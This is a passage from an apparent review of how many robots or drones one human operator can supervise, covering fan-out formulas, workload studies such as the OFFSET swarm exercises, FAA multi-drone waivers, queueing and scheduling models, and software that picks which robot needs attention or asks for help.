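Crandall and co-workers derive the formula this way in their 2005 paper and treat the result as an upper bound for identical, independent robots. "Independent" means that no robot can do another's job and that no robot's performance depends on another's. For a mixed team, they check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to serve all the others. This test can reject a team that the operator could manage with a sensible schedule. Suppose drones B and C can fly alone for 60 seconds but drone A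 for only 20. Serving B and C takes 15 seconds each, or 30 in total, so the team fails the test. But the operator could serve the drones in the order A, B, A, C and never leave A alone for more than 15 seconds.

Fan-out also depends on the performance threshold. If the people using the images accept slightly worse ones, the neglect time might rise from 60 seconds to 90, which would raise fan-out from 5 to 7 with the same drones and operator.

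### Adding wait time

The formula assumes that the operator reaches each robot at the moment it needs help. In practice, robots often spend time waiting in a degraded state. A drone may wait in a queue while the operator serves another drone, or wait during the interaction itself while the operator decides what to do. It may also wait because the operator has not noticed that it stopped. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added this wait time (WT) to the formula:

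FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 15 seconds on average, fan-out falls from 5 to 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3.

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of identical, independent drones, accounting for wait time lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise by up to 67%. Lost situation awareness caused most of the waiting. Automation reduced the problem, but waits caused by lost awareness still lowered the predicted number by 36% in a highly automated system where the operator only managed exceptions.

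The formula may overstate the effect of queues. When drone 2 waits because the operator is busy with drone 1, the formula already counts that time as drone 1's interaction time. But queues get longer as the team grows, so a wait time measured with two drones will probably be too short for eight.

Neglect time depends mainly on the autonomous agents, because a drone that can steer around obstacles can run longer without the operator. Interaction time depends mainly on the interface, and wait time mainly on the operator's attention. But all three also depend on the other parts of the system. Neglect time is shorter if the operator gives the drone a poor route. Interaction time is longer for a novice, or for a drone that needs ten waypoints instead of one goal. Wait time is shorter if the interface flags a stopped drone, but the drone must first detect that it has stopped. Crandall and co-workers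 therefore measure neglect and interaction times for a particular combination of autonomy and interface.

### Testing the formulas with two to eight robots

Crandall and Cummings tested how well such formulas predict fan-out in their simulated maze. After training and practice, each of the twelve participants completed six eight-minute sessions. The first four sessions used teams of two, four, six and eight robots, in an order that varied between participants. The fifth and sixth sessions repeated the team sizes of the first and second.

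Participants had to get as many objects as possible out of the maze, which "blew up" when time ran out and destroyed any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects removed minus the number of robots lost. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States, a substitute for real work such as identifying an object in a video feed.

The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they reached objects deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots than teams of two and four. Some participants misjudged the robots' speed or the time needed to find a city, and others sent too many robots into the maze near the end.

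Overall, the most effective teams had between four and six robots. This result depends on the scoring, which gave a lost robot the same weight as a collected object. If a lost robot counted as much as three objects, smaller teams would do better by comparison.

Crandall and Cummings also measured the quantities behind fan-out, using one metric from each of their three classes. They used interaction time for interaction efficiency and neglect time for neglect efficiency. For attention allocation efficiency, they estimated how often participants chose the right robot to help.

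Interaction time hardly changed with team size, and was 2.34 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. As the team grew, participants less often chose the robot that a simulation estimated was best.

Neglect time rose sharply with team size, even though the robots' software stayed the same. With two robots, participants had time to spare and tended to micromanage. If a robot seemed to move erratically, they changed its goal or route, which ended its neglect period early. With eight robots, they focused on overall strategy and usually left each robot alone until it reached its goal. They also sent robots deeper into the maze, so each trip took longer.

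The way Crandall and Cummings measured neglect time contributed to this. They measured until the robot reached its goal or the participant returned to it, whichever came first, so the result reflects both how long the robot could work alone and how long the participant was willing to leave it. Suppose an operator with two drones has time to spare and interrupts each one after 20 seconds, although it could fly alone for 60. With an interaction time of 15 seconds, the formula would give a fan-out of about 2.3 instead of 5, making the drones look less autonomous than they are.

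This change in neglect time undermined some of the predictions. Crandall and Cummings compared four methods, applying each to the data from one team size at a time:

| Method | What it uses | Predicted fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Average number of robots active at once | Rose with the size of the measured team; about 4 from the eight-robot data |
| NT/IT + 1 | Neglect and interaction time | Rose almost in a straight line; within 4 to 6 from the six- and eight-robot data |
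| NT/(IT + WT) + 1 | The same, plus wait time | Fairly consistent, but too low |
| Performance | Interaction time, and average performance with and without attention | 3 from the two-, four- and eight-robot data; 5 from the six-robot data |

None of the methods consistently predicted the observed four to six robots. The activity method cannot work with a small team, because a team of two never has more than two active robots, however capable the operator is. Including wait time made the predictions more consistent because it offset the changes in neglect time. Crandall and Cummings take this as evidence that a good prediction needs metrics from all three classes.

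They then built a simulation to predict the whole score. They used the data for one team size to model how robots performed with and without attention, how participants chose the next robot, and how long that choice took. They ran the model for every team size and averaged 10,000 samples for each prediction.

The simulation reproduced the general pattern and was reasonably accurate for the team size that supplied the data. It predicted slightly too few objects collected and slightly too many robots lost. Accuracy fell for team sizes further from the measured one, especially when the data came from teams of two. The simulation assumed that people and robots would behave the same way regardless of team size, although neglect time and participants' choices both changed with it.

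Designers should test with a team close to the intended size. The experiment cannot establish a general limit on how many real robots one person can supervise, partly because its robots always had exact data on their own positions.

### Limits found with other tasks

Other simulations produced different limits. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* cites experiments in which operators controlled one to twelve aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on the level of autonomy. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a simulated search by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though they suspected that this number depended heavily on the task.

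Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) found that one person could supervise at most about 16 missiles that flew themselves. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, performance and situation awareness were significantly worse, so the comfortable limit was probably somewhat lower. Performance tended to drop once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time.

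The missile operators could manage more vehicles than the maze participants, probably because each missile required less work. A missile already had a route and a target, and the operator had to act only when a new target appeared. In the maze, participants had to give every robot a new goal at the end of each trip and help it with each object.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest figures come from DARPA's OFFSET exercises, where operators commanded groups of robots. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) firmly conclude that one person can. They studied two commanders on a team led by Raytheon BBN during the final exercise, in November 2021.

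The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the robots on a three-dimensional model of a mock town. Many of the robots launched in phases, following a mission plan prepared in advance. The commander could also call plays, known as tactics, such as surveying a building. Software could then choose suitable robots near the target, and the robots planned their own routes.

The figure of 100 depends on whether simulated robots are included and whether the robots had to be working at the same time. On 16 November, one commander deployed 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. After the team added 30 simulated robots, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. The next day, one commander had more than 100 simulated robots working at once. On 18 November, two commanders shared the job and deployed 110 different vehicles.

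These shifts support the claim that one person can direct more than 100 vehicles through this interface. They are weaker evidence that one person can direct 100 real robots flying and driving at the same time, because simulated robots always started their tasks when ordered and could not get stuck behind one another. Real robots sometimes behaved in ways that the commander didn't want and the software didn't predict.

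#### How the team estimated workload

The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter measured the noise in the room. The researchers used neural networks to estimate cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload from these signals. The headset had no eye tracker, so for visual workload they used an average from a model of an earlier laboratory task, in which one person supervised one simulated aircraft.

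Software combined the five components into an overall estimate every five seconds. On a scale from 0 to 100, an estimate of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload.

Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) reached the overload threshold, and none fell into the underload range. Eight shifts included some overload, and the longest continuous period of it lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

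Some periods were busier than average. On 16 November, visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the shift, and the commander tried to keep as many robots moving as possible. In that period, 16% of the workload estimates reached overload, compared with about 5% during the rest of the shift. The commander had to free robots that were blocking one another and work out which ones the exercise's simulated hazards had disabled.

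The longest overload came on 17 November, while the communications network was failing and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated robots, fewer than in the largest swarm. Faults can therefore create more work than a large number of robots that behave as expected.

The commanders' accounts also suggest that the type of command mattered more than the number of robots. One commander felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose robots for a tactic. In shifts that mixed real and simulated robots, the software might launch a real drone while people were in the launch area, so the commander had to select the simulated robots one by one. This was tedious and left little attention for anything else.

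#### How far the result reaches

The 3.1% figure is uncertain. Visual workload was represented by a fixed average, so the estimate could not show when the commander had too much to look at, and one commander thought vision contributed more to overall workload than any other component. The noise meter gave usable readings in only five shifts, and for about 22% of the data points in those. The team replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that stress raised the estimates of physical workload, so some apparent overload may have been nervousness in front of visitors.

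The commanders rated their own workload about every ten minutes. Their ratings were generally lower than the sensor-based estimates, averaging 33 out of 100 compared with 47. But a commander who is too busy may miss a rating, as happened during one overload on 17 November.

Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017, so a newly trained operator might have much more trouble. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but the study did not compare performance across controlled team sizes. It cannot show whether 100 robots achieved more than 50, or at what number performance would have started to fall.

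The robots' perception task was also unusually easy. Printed tags represented people, explosives and other items, and the robots identified each one by reading its code, so the commander did not have to judge blurred images or correct many false detections. Adams and colleagues note that a less reliable recognition system could increase the workload.

### Ratios in use in 2025 and 2026

In everyday operations, one person usually supervises far fewer robots. In the United States, a pilot needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly several small drones at once, according to the FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* page.

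Several recent approvals allow one pilot to oversee up to four drones. *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by the drone manufacturer Skydio, lists approvals for the Las Vegas police in September 2025, the New York Power Authority in January 2026 and 12 more police agencies afterwards. "BVLOS" means "beyond visual line of sight", where the pilot cannot see the drone directly. The trade publication DroneXL (2026) expects the approvals to matter most for agencies that cannot afford a pilot for every drone dock.

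One pilot overseeing four drones may have to follow one mission or four, depending on the task. In one of Skydio's examples, a police pilot watches an emergency through one drone and calls a second when the first runs low on battery. The software flies the first drone home, so the pilot still has only one scene to watch. In another example, the pilot starts four pre-programmed inspections and supervises their progress, dividing attention among all four.

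Titan Protection (2026), a security company, announced FAA approval for the same ratio. Its software dismisses routine events, such as moving animals or vegetation, and passes incidents involving people or vehicles to the pilot. The pilot has fewer images to examine but may never learn about an intruder the software mistakes for an animal.

The FAA typically limits public-safety pilots to about four drones after reviewing each system, according to Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*. Other operators have permission to fly more. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver Number 107W-2025-03126* (2025) allows Falcon Unmanned Systems to fly up to 12 drones with one pilot, and *Certificate of Waiver Number 107W-2025-04534* (2026) allows Enhanced Patrol up to six.

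The conditions explain much of the difference. Falcon's 12 drones must follow pre-planned waypoints within a virtual boundary called a geofence. They may fly only in daylight, and each must carry a parachute. The pilot may take manual control in an abnormal situation.

Some of these conditions affect the quantities in the fan-out formula. Pre-planned routes lengthen neglect time, because a drone needs no new instructions unless something goes wrong. The waiver also requires alerts for problems such as a lost control link, which should shorten wait time. Each drone's controller must be clearly labeled and within the pilot's reach, so the pilot can find the right one faster in an emergency.

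Under Enhanced Patrol's waiver, one pilot may control six drones, but an electronic observer must work in the same operations centre. Either the pilot or the observer may monitor the system that detects other aircraft. Describing this arrangement as one person to six drones would leave out the observer.

The waivers set conditions under which the FAA considers the flights safe. The numbers 4, 6 and 12 are legal limits for particular operations, not measurements of fan-out, since the waivers do not include experiments on how pilots performed with different numbers of drones.

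Ukraine uses multi-drone control to deliver cargo at the front. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (November 2026), the operator marks an area on a map and the software plans routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

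The ministry does not give the number of drones per operator, but the staggered take-offs suggest how one person could manage several. Suppose each outbound flight lasts 30 minutes and the operator must control the drone manually for the last three minutes. If the drones arrive three minutes apart, the operator can guide them in one at a time. With NT = 27 minutes and IT = 3 minutes, the formula gives a fan-out of 10. If two drones arrived together, one would have to wait, possibly within range of enemy fire.

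The ministry reports that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the technology. This is evidence that the technology is useful, though the battalion may also have had more drones, better weather or more cargo to deliver. The increase also does not show how many drones each operator could handle safely.

### Why a ratio means little on its own

The ratio of robots to operators does not account for the time an operator spends on other duties. In the worked example, the fan-out was 5 when each interaction took 15 seconds and each drone could then fly alone for 60 seconds. Supervising five drones would take all the operator's time, leaving none for classifying images.

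Suppose each drone also sends an image every two minutes, and each image takes 20 seconds to classify. Supervising one drone takes 15 seconds in every 75, or 20% of the operator's time, and classifying its images takes another 17%. Two drones would keep the operator busy about 73% of the time. A third would raise the total to 110%, more time than the operator has. The images therefore reduce the limit from five drones to two, although neither the drones nor their interface has changed.

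Commanding robots as a group may not become more work as the group grows. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, cites studies in which the number of human instructions or the workload did not change significantly with swarm size. Under such conditions, one person could plausibly command 100 robots but might struggle to diagnose faults in ten of them individually. Hunt and colleagues likewise consider it impractical to define one manageable swarm size for every task, interface and type of swarm.

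Other people may also do part of the work. In the OFFSET exercises that Adams and colleagues studied, staff changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the software that passed commands to the robots. A team leader sometimes told the commander which tactics to use. Taranta and colleagues, from another OFFSET team, describe five human roles. Their "swarm commander" sets objectives and revises the plan, while a separate "swarm operator" directly commands the robots. A ratio that counts only the person at the controls would leave out most of these people.

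Adding a second operator divides the work but also creates a need to coordinate. When two commanders shared the swarm on 18 November, one felt that the workload had fallen and the other that it had risen. The latter had to explain actions that might conflict and work out which commander had caused events near their shared boundary.

Fan-out formulas use averages, so they work best when robots need attention at different times. But bad weather or a network fault can affect many robots at once. If 12 drones stop together and each needs 15 seconds of attention, the last one waits 165 seconds. An operator who can supervise 12 drones on an ordinary day may therefore be unable to recover them all in an emergency. On 17 November, drones of one model began to fall in strong wind just as the commander's display stopped receiving their positions, and the commander could not start recalling them until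 the connection returned.

A NASA-sponsored working group is studying these limits for aircraft. Aptima (2026), the company that leads its meetings, reports that the right ratio of aircraft to operators depends on the surrounding air traffic, the size of the monitored area and the operator's role. One subgroup is developing simulations of how and when people need to intervene, which fleet operators could run thousands of times before applying for certification. Those simulations will need realistic data on how often several aircraft need help at once, which an average neglect time does not measure.

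## Scheduling the operator and the robots together

Unlike the fan-out formulas, queueing theory shows how long a robot or an image waits when several need the operator at once. It treats the operator as a server, like a cashier, and the robots' images and problems as customers.

### The operator as a server

Suppose each of the four drones sends an image every 40 seconds and the operator takes 8 seconds to judge one. The operator's utilisation, the share of time spent busy, is:

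utilisation = (number of drones × time per image) / interval between one drone's images = (4 × 8) / 40 = 80%

An engineer then improves the routes, so that each drone sends an image every 30 seconds. Judging the images would now take 107% of the operator's time. The drones send 480 images an hour and the operator can judge at most 450, so the backlog grows by 30 images an hour. After one hour, a new image waits four minutes. A display aid that cuts the judgement time to 6 seconds brings utilisation back to 80%, and the operator handles 480 images an hour instead of the original 360.

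Utilisation also determines the wait. If images arrive at random and judgement times vary widely (in the textbook model, they follow an exponential distribution), then:

average wait = time per image × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

| Design | Interval | Time per image | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 s | 8 s | 80% | 32 s |
| Faster routes | 30 s | 8 s | 107% | Keeps growing |
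| Faster routes and display aid | 30 s | 6 s | 80% | 24 s |

The wait rises steeply as utilisation approaches 100%. In the original design, an operator who slowed from 8 seconds per image to 9 would be busy 90% of the time, and the average wait would rise from 32 seconds to 81. But if one image arrived exactly every 10 seconds and each took exactly 8 seconds, no image would wait. Smoothing the arrivals can therefore help as much as speeding up the operator.

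The example assumes that every image needs a judgement, that images never expire, that the operator has no other work and that the drones keep flying without waiting for the operator. If each drone instead circled its site until the operator answered, the queue could never exceed four images, and an overload would leave drones waiting.

The example also assumes that queue length does not affect judgement time or accuracy, which is its least realistic assumption. In the model of Srivastava and colleagues, operators start tasks more slowly when they are very busy or nearly idle, and in the drift-diffusion model people who hurry make more mistakes. An operator facing 107% demand might keep up by giving each image 7.5 seconds and missing more targets, which would not appear in a log of the queue. The display aid may also help less than expected. Deza and colleagues' search aid increased the number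 of completed clips only slightly, because searching was a small part of the task.

### How long to spend on each image

Srivastava and colleagues describe two ways to design a mixed team and use the second for their surveillance mission. In the first, operators take as long as they like, and the software adapts the robots and the order of tasks to them. In the second, the software also advises operators how long to spend on each task.

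The advice balances accuracy against delay. In simplified form, the value of spending t seconds on an image is:

value = w × P(correct after t seconds) − c × n × t

Here w is the importance of the image, c is the value that each queued image loses per second, and n is the number of images in the queue, including the current one. Srivastava and colleagues average the queue length at the start and end of the task, because new images arrive while the operator is looking at the current one.

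The table uses invented accuracies, with w = 100 and c = 1.

| Viewing time | Chance of a correct answer | Value, 1 in queue | Value, 5 in queue | Value, 8 in queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s (a guess) | 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 s | 70% | 66 | 50 | 38 |
| 6 s | 82% | 76 | 52 | 34 |
| 8 s | 90% | 82 | 50 | 26 |
| 10 s | 94% | 84 | 44 | 14 |
| 12 s | 95% | 83 | 35 | −1 |

With one image in the queue, the operator should look at it for 10 seconds. With five, the best time falls to 6 seconds. With eight, a guess has the highest value, so the operator should skip the image. The tool should then mark the image as unjudged instead of recording the guess.

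The table considers only the current image, but time spent on it also affects how long the queue will be for later ones. The full method therefore looks several tasks ahead:

1. The software estimates how the operator's accuracy on each image will rise with viewing time.
2. It predicts which images will arrive next, using expected values in place of random ones.
3. It chooses the viewing times that give the highest total value over the next several tasks.
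4. It shows the operator only the first of these times, then checks the queue and plans again.

Control engineers call this certainty-equivalent receding-horizon control. "Certainty-equivalent" refers to the second step, and "receding horizon" to planning repeatedly over a window that moves forward.

In this mission, the operator's answers also affect the queue, because the vehicle more often visits regions where an anomaly seems likely. A false alarm can add more images of the same empty region to the queue.

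The first step is the hardest to get right because the software needs an accuracy curve for each image before anyone has looked at it. If the curve overestimates accuracy for a blurred image, the software will advise the operator to move on too early.

### Which task comes first

Srivastava and colleagues have the operator take images in order of arrival, but other methods change the order. Suppose two drones have stopped, and one needs 5 seconds of help while the other needs 40. If the operator first helps the drone that needs 40 seconds, the drones wait 40 and 45 seconds, or 85 in total. Helping the other drone first cuts the waits to 5 and 45 seconds, or 50 in total. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* proposes a rule favouring human tasks that soon let a robot work alone again. In simulations, the rule reduced downtime compared with standard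 rules, and the operator also completed tasks faster.

Tasks can also differ in value. Bertuccelli, Beckers and Cummings (2010), in *Developing Operator Models for UAV Search Scheduling*, consider a mission in which each drone waits over one target and the operator searches the images one target at a time, without interruption. One of their examples has five targets.

| Target | Points | Search time | Available from | Expected points |
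|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 52 | 28 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 64 | 25 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 78 | 22 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 96 | 26 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 118 | 24 | 0.8 |

The expected points account for the chance that the operator misses the target. Target 5 is worth the most, but its expected points imply that the operator would find it only 11% of the time.

Suppose the mission lasts 245 time units. By points alone, the best choice is targets 3 and 5, which are worth 14.3 points and take until time 218. But their expected value is 3.2, while targets 1, 2 and 3 also fit within the mission and have an expected value of 5.0. Bertuccelli and colleagues list targets 1, 2 and 3 as the best choice even by points alone, which is inconsistent with their own figures. The example still shows how a model of the operator can change the schedule.

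The detection chances come from a curve fitted to earlier experiments, in which operators who searched for longer were less likely to find the target. In the drift-diffusion model, accuracy instead rises with time. Bertuccelli and colleagues take the curve as evidence that accuracy can degrade during a search. But people also search longer when a target is hard to see, so the difficulty of the targets may explain the curve. In that case, cutting a search short would not make the operator more accurate.

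Search times are also uncertain. Bertuccelli and colleagues found that they follow a lognormal distribution, in which most searches are fairly short and a few are very long. *Scenario-based robust scheduling for collaborative human-UAV visual search tasks* shows that errors in the assumed search times make a scheduling algorithm perform worse.

Scheduling by average times can make the operator miss a deadline. Suppose image A takes 6 seconds three times out of four and 30 seconds otherwise, which averages 12, and image B always takes 10 seconds. The operator must finish B within 24 seconds and A within 40. A scheduler that uses averages accepts either order, since both images would be finished after 22 seconds on average. But if A comes first and takes 30 seconds, the operator finishes B at 40 seconds, which is 16 seconds late. If B comes first, the operator always meets both deadlines.

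A scenario-based scheduler finds the safer order by testing each plan against many possible sets of response times:

1. It draws sets of times from the operator's past performance. Each set is a scenario.
2. It calculates when each task would finish in every scenario.
3. It chooses the order that performs well across the scenarios while keeping to the time limits.

*Coordination Strategies for Human Supervisory Control of Robotic Teams*, Peters's dissertation, uses this approach to order the operator's tasks, with the aim of improving average performance and reducing variation. Peters expresses the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear and some decisions must be whole numbers, such as 1 if image B comes first and 0 if it does not.

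The protection covers only response times similar to those in the scenarios. If those times all come from rested operators, the plan may fail at the end of a night shift. Adding very slow response times makes the plan safer but may leave the operator idle on most days.

Finding the best schedule can also take too long. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (2022) considers how one operator can help several robots, each with a series of tasks, finish all their missions as early as possible. The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. A scheduler for a live mission therefore often has to use a good plan that may not be the best one.

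### Planning routes and schedules together

The methods above mostly take the drones' arrivals as given and adjust the operator's work. In the last part of the dissertation, Peters schedules the arrivals and the operator's work together. The planner is designed to keep the operator's task load in the range where people perform well and to avoid making drones loiter unnecessarily.

Suppose drones A and B would each reach a site in 20 seconds, and the operator needs 8 seconds to review each image. B's image would have to wait. But if B has another site 28 seconds away, it could go there first and arrive just as the operator finishes with A's image. This spreads out the operator's work and neither drone loiters, though B's whole tour may become longer. Planning routes only to minimise flying time would give no reason to make this change.

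The full problem has too many combinations for a large mission. There are about 479 million orders for 12 site visits, even before the planner decides which drone makes each visit or when the operator looks at the images. Peters therefore plans over a moving time window:

1. The planner takes the current positions of the drones and the operator's current workload.
2. It jointly chooses routes and operator tasks for a limited period ahead.
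3. The drones and the operator carry out the first part of the plan.
4. The window moves forward, and the planner repeats the process with updated information.

If the window covers only the next four of the 12 visits, the number of possible orders falls to 11,880. But the planner may create a cluster of images just beyond the window, so its plan can be worse than the best complete one. Peters can also add scenarios to protect the plan against uncertain response times. Peters, Surana and Bullo (2018) returned to the combined problem in *Robust Scheduling and Routing for Collaborative Human/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Surveillance Missions*.

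In the queueing example, a joint planner would gain little by using the faster routes without the display aid. It could keep the drones at one image every 40 seconds until the aid was ready, or use the spare flying time to take better images.

*Incorporating human factor considerations in unmanned aerial vehicle routing* presents a mathematical model that plans for drones and operators together. Siboulet, Bit-Monnot and colleagues (2024), in *Plan Generation for Multi-Robot Missions Requiring Active Operator Involvement*, explicitly consider the operator's cognitive load when planning for several robots. All such planners depend on a good estimate of how much work the operator can handle. If the estimate is too low, the drones will fly slower routes for no benefit.

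### Letting software choose the next robot

A good schedule helps only if the operator follows it. Operators can choose which robot to attend to next, software can recommend or select one, or a robot can ask for help.

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) compared the first two options in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, using the maze game from Crandall and Cummings's earlier experiment. In a first study with 16 people, teams of eight robots again scored worse than teams of six. Participants could have avoided this by leaving two robots unused, but only three did.

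Crandall and colleagues used data from this study to model how long participants took to choose a robot and to help it, and what the robots did with and without help. They then searched for a better strategy. For each of the eight minutes, a strategy ranked the conditions a robot could be in, such as waiting for a goal. With 24 possible rankings per minute, there were about 110 billion strategies, so the search used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. The model predicted that the best strategy would raise the score by nearly three points.

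Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in three modes. In manual mode, they chose each robot themselves. In guided mode, the interface highlighted the recommended robots, but participants could choose any robot. In automatic mode, they pressed "Next" and the software selected the robot.

| | Manual | Guided | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the model's strategy | About 50% | About 60% | Over 95% |
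| Time to help a robot, compared with manual | – | About 0.6 s longer | About 1.6 s longer |

The predicted gain did not appear. Average scores were lowest in automatic mode, although the differences between the three modes were not statistically significant. Participants in automatic mode needed extra time to understand the situation of a robot they had not chosen. When Crandall and colleagues put these longer times into the model, its predictions matched the results.

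A delay this long can matter a great deal when the operator is already busy. If automatic selection added 1.6 seconds to each 8-second image in the original queueing example, utilisation would rise from 80% to 96%, and the average wait from 32 seconds to almost four minutes.

Changes in equipment also affected the model's accuracy. Between the two studies, a computer upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive, and the average visual search time fell from 20 seconds to 15, which alone made the original predictions wrong.

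Eight of the 12 participants liked guided mode best, and eight liked automatic mode least, but participants rated their workload lowest in automatic mode. Crandall and colleagues conclude that models should guide attention rather than dictate it. The experiment supports this mainly through participants' preferences and the model's fragility, since guided mode did not raise the score either.

#### Learning from the operator's own choices

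Automatic selection was more successful in a later experiment. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) trained software to choose the robot that the user would have chosen given enough time to look at all of them. Users first supervised four robots, few enough to watch at once. The software learned from their choices and then helped them supervise 12.

It gives each robot a score φ for how useful it would be to take control, and assumes that:

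P(user chooses robot i) = e^φ(i) / (sum of e^φ(j) over all robots j)

This method treats each choice as a comparison. If a user helps robot 2 while robot 3 is also in trouble, the software infers only that robot 2 was more urgent. A simpler method treats robot 3 as if it needed no help. In a test with a simulated user, the comparison method matched the user's true first choice 79% of the time, and the simpler method matched it 32% of the time.

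Twelve people then guided 12 simulated robots through a video-game environment with hazards. In one condition they chose robots themselves, and in the other the software regularly switched them to the robot with the highest score. The teams performed significantly better with automatic switching, and participants rated the task easier (4.5 out of 7 for ease, compared with 2.9). In a pilot test, Swamy and colleagues had tried highlighting the suggested robot, as in Crandall's guided mode, but users found this confusing and preferred automatic switching.

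The tasks may explain the different results. Swamy's participants steered one robot at a time with arrow keys, and each robot was in its own environment. They could probably understand a new robot's situation quickly. In the maze game, participants had to set goals and plan for the end of the mission, so an unexpected switch could disrupt their strategy. The software also differed, since Swamy's copied each user's preferences while Crandall's imposed a strategy that many users disagreed with.

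Software that copies a user's choices can at best match that user's judgement. Copying also assumes that people would want to make the same choices with 12 robots as with four. This may often be false, since Crandall and Cummings found that people micromanaged small teams and focused on strategy with large ones. Swamy and colleagues leave such changes in behaviour to future work.

#### Ranking a fleet that learns

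When robots share a policy learned from human corrections, helping one robot can improve all of them. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a family of methods for assigning a few supervisors to many such robots. The software gives every robot a priority score and sends each free supervisor to the highest-scoring robot that isn't already being helped. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free. Supervisors must stay with a robot for a minimum time so that they don't keep switching between robots.

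The best-performing method ranks robots in this order:

1. Robots that have failed and need a person to reset them.
2. Robots whose policy is uncertain what to do.
3. Robots that are likely to fail soon.

At the start of training, the method leaves failed robots idle. The policy is still poor, so a reset robot would probably fail again, and supervisors can contribute more by demonstrating the task.

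Hoque and colleagues tested the method with 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors on three tasks, including walking and handling a cube. They measured the return on human effort, which is essentially the number of successes divided by the human time spent helping. The method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the methods they compared it with.

However, the supervisors in these simulations were trained programs. They were assumed to understand every robot's situation perfectly and switch without delay, which leaves out the losses from switching that Crandall and colleagues found. In a physical test with four robot arms and two people, the method still did best, but only by a small margin. Uncertainty was a less useful signal there because people often chose arbitrarily between equally good ways to push a block, so the policy learned to be uncertain in situations where it didn't need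 help.

### When a robot asks for help

A robot can also send a request when its software detects a problem. The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as an alert when the robot has barely moved for 12 seconds. Such a rule can interrupt the operator for a robot that would soon have freed itself or that the operator cannot help.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict how much progress a robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help. The network uses the robot's recent movement, its exploration progress and a map of nearby obstacles. These predictions shape what the network learns, and a separate part of it decides whether to send an alert.

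The training data came from 134 simulated missions in tunnel-like environments, including material from the earlier study of how novices and experts intervene. Training rewarded the software for exploration and for alerts that led to useful help, and penalized it for unnecessary alerts.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether human help caused the progress that followed it. They replayed 40 simulated situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average with the intervention, so it had not simply recovered by itself.

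Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. Each completed three 10-minute sessions, one without alerts, one with rule-based alerts and one with learned alerts. The fixed rules triggered an alert when the robot was not moving or not exploring new area. Throughout each session, participants also checked the robot's object detections, so they could not watch the robot all the time.

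| Average result | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Time to recover after an alert | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |

The learned alerts led to significantly more exploration and lower workload than either alternative. Differences in recovery time and trust were not significant. Participants said alerts helped most when they were busy checking objects.

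This is good evidence that asking for help less often, at better moments, can help a busy operator. But the study used only one robot, and several robots would compete for the operator's attention. If four robots each sent 10.7 alerts in 10 minutes, the operator would receive one every 14 seconds on average. With the fixed rules, it would be one every 9 seconds. Even the better alerts could produce a long queue, and a yes-or-no alert does not show which robot to help first. One possible solution is to rank the requests by how much the operator's help is likely to achieve, as the fleet methods rank robots. Jiang and colleagues leave teams of robots to future work.

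Predicting whether help will be useful also carries a risk. When the robot was unlikely to make progress alone, the software sent fewer alerts if it predicted that a person's help would make little difference. This saves the operator's time, but an operator who relies on alerts might not learn that a robot is stuck where earlier interventions failed. A separate status display could show such robots without interrupting the operator.

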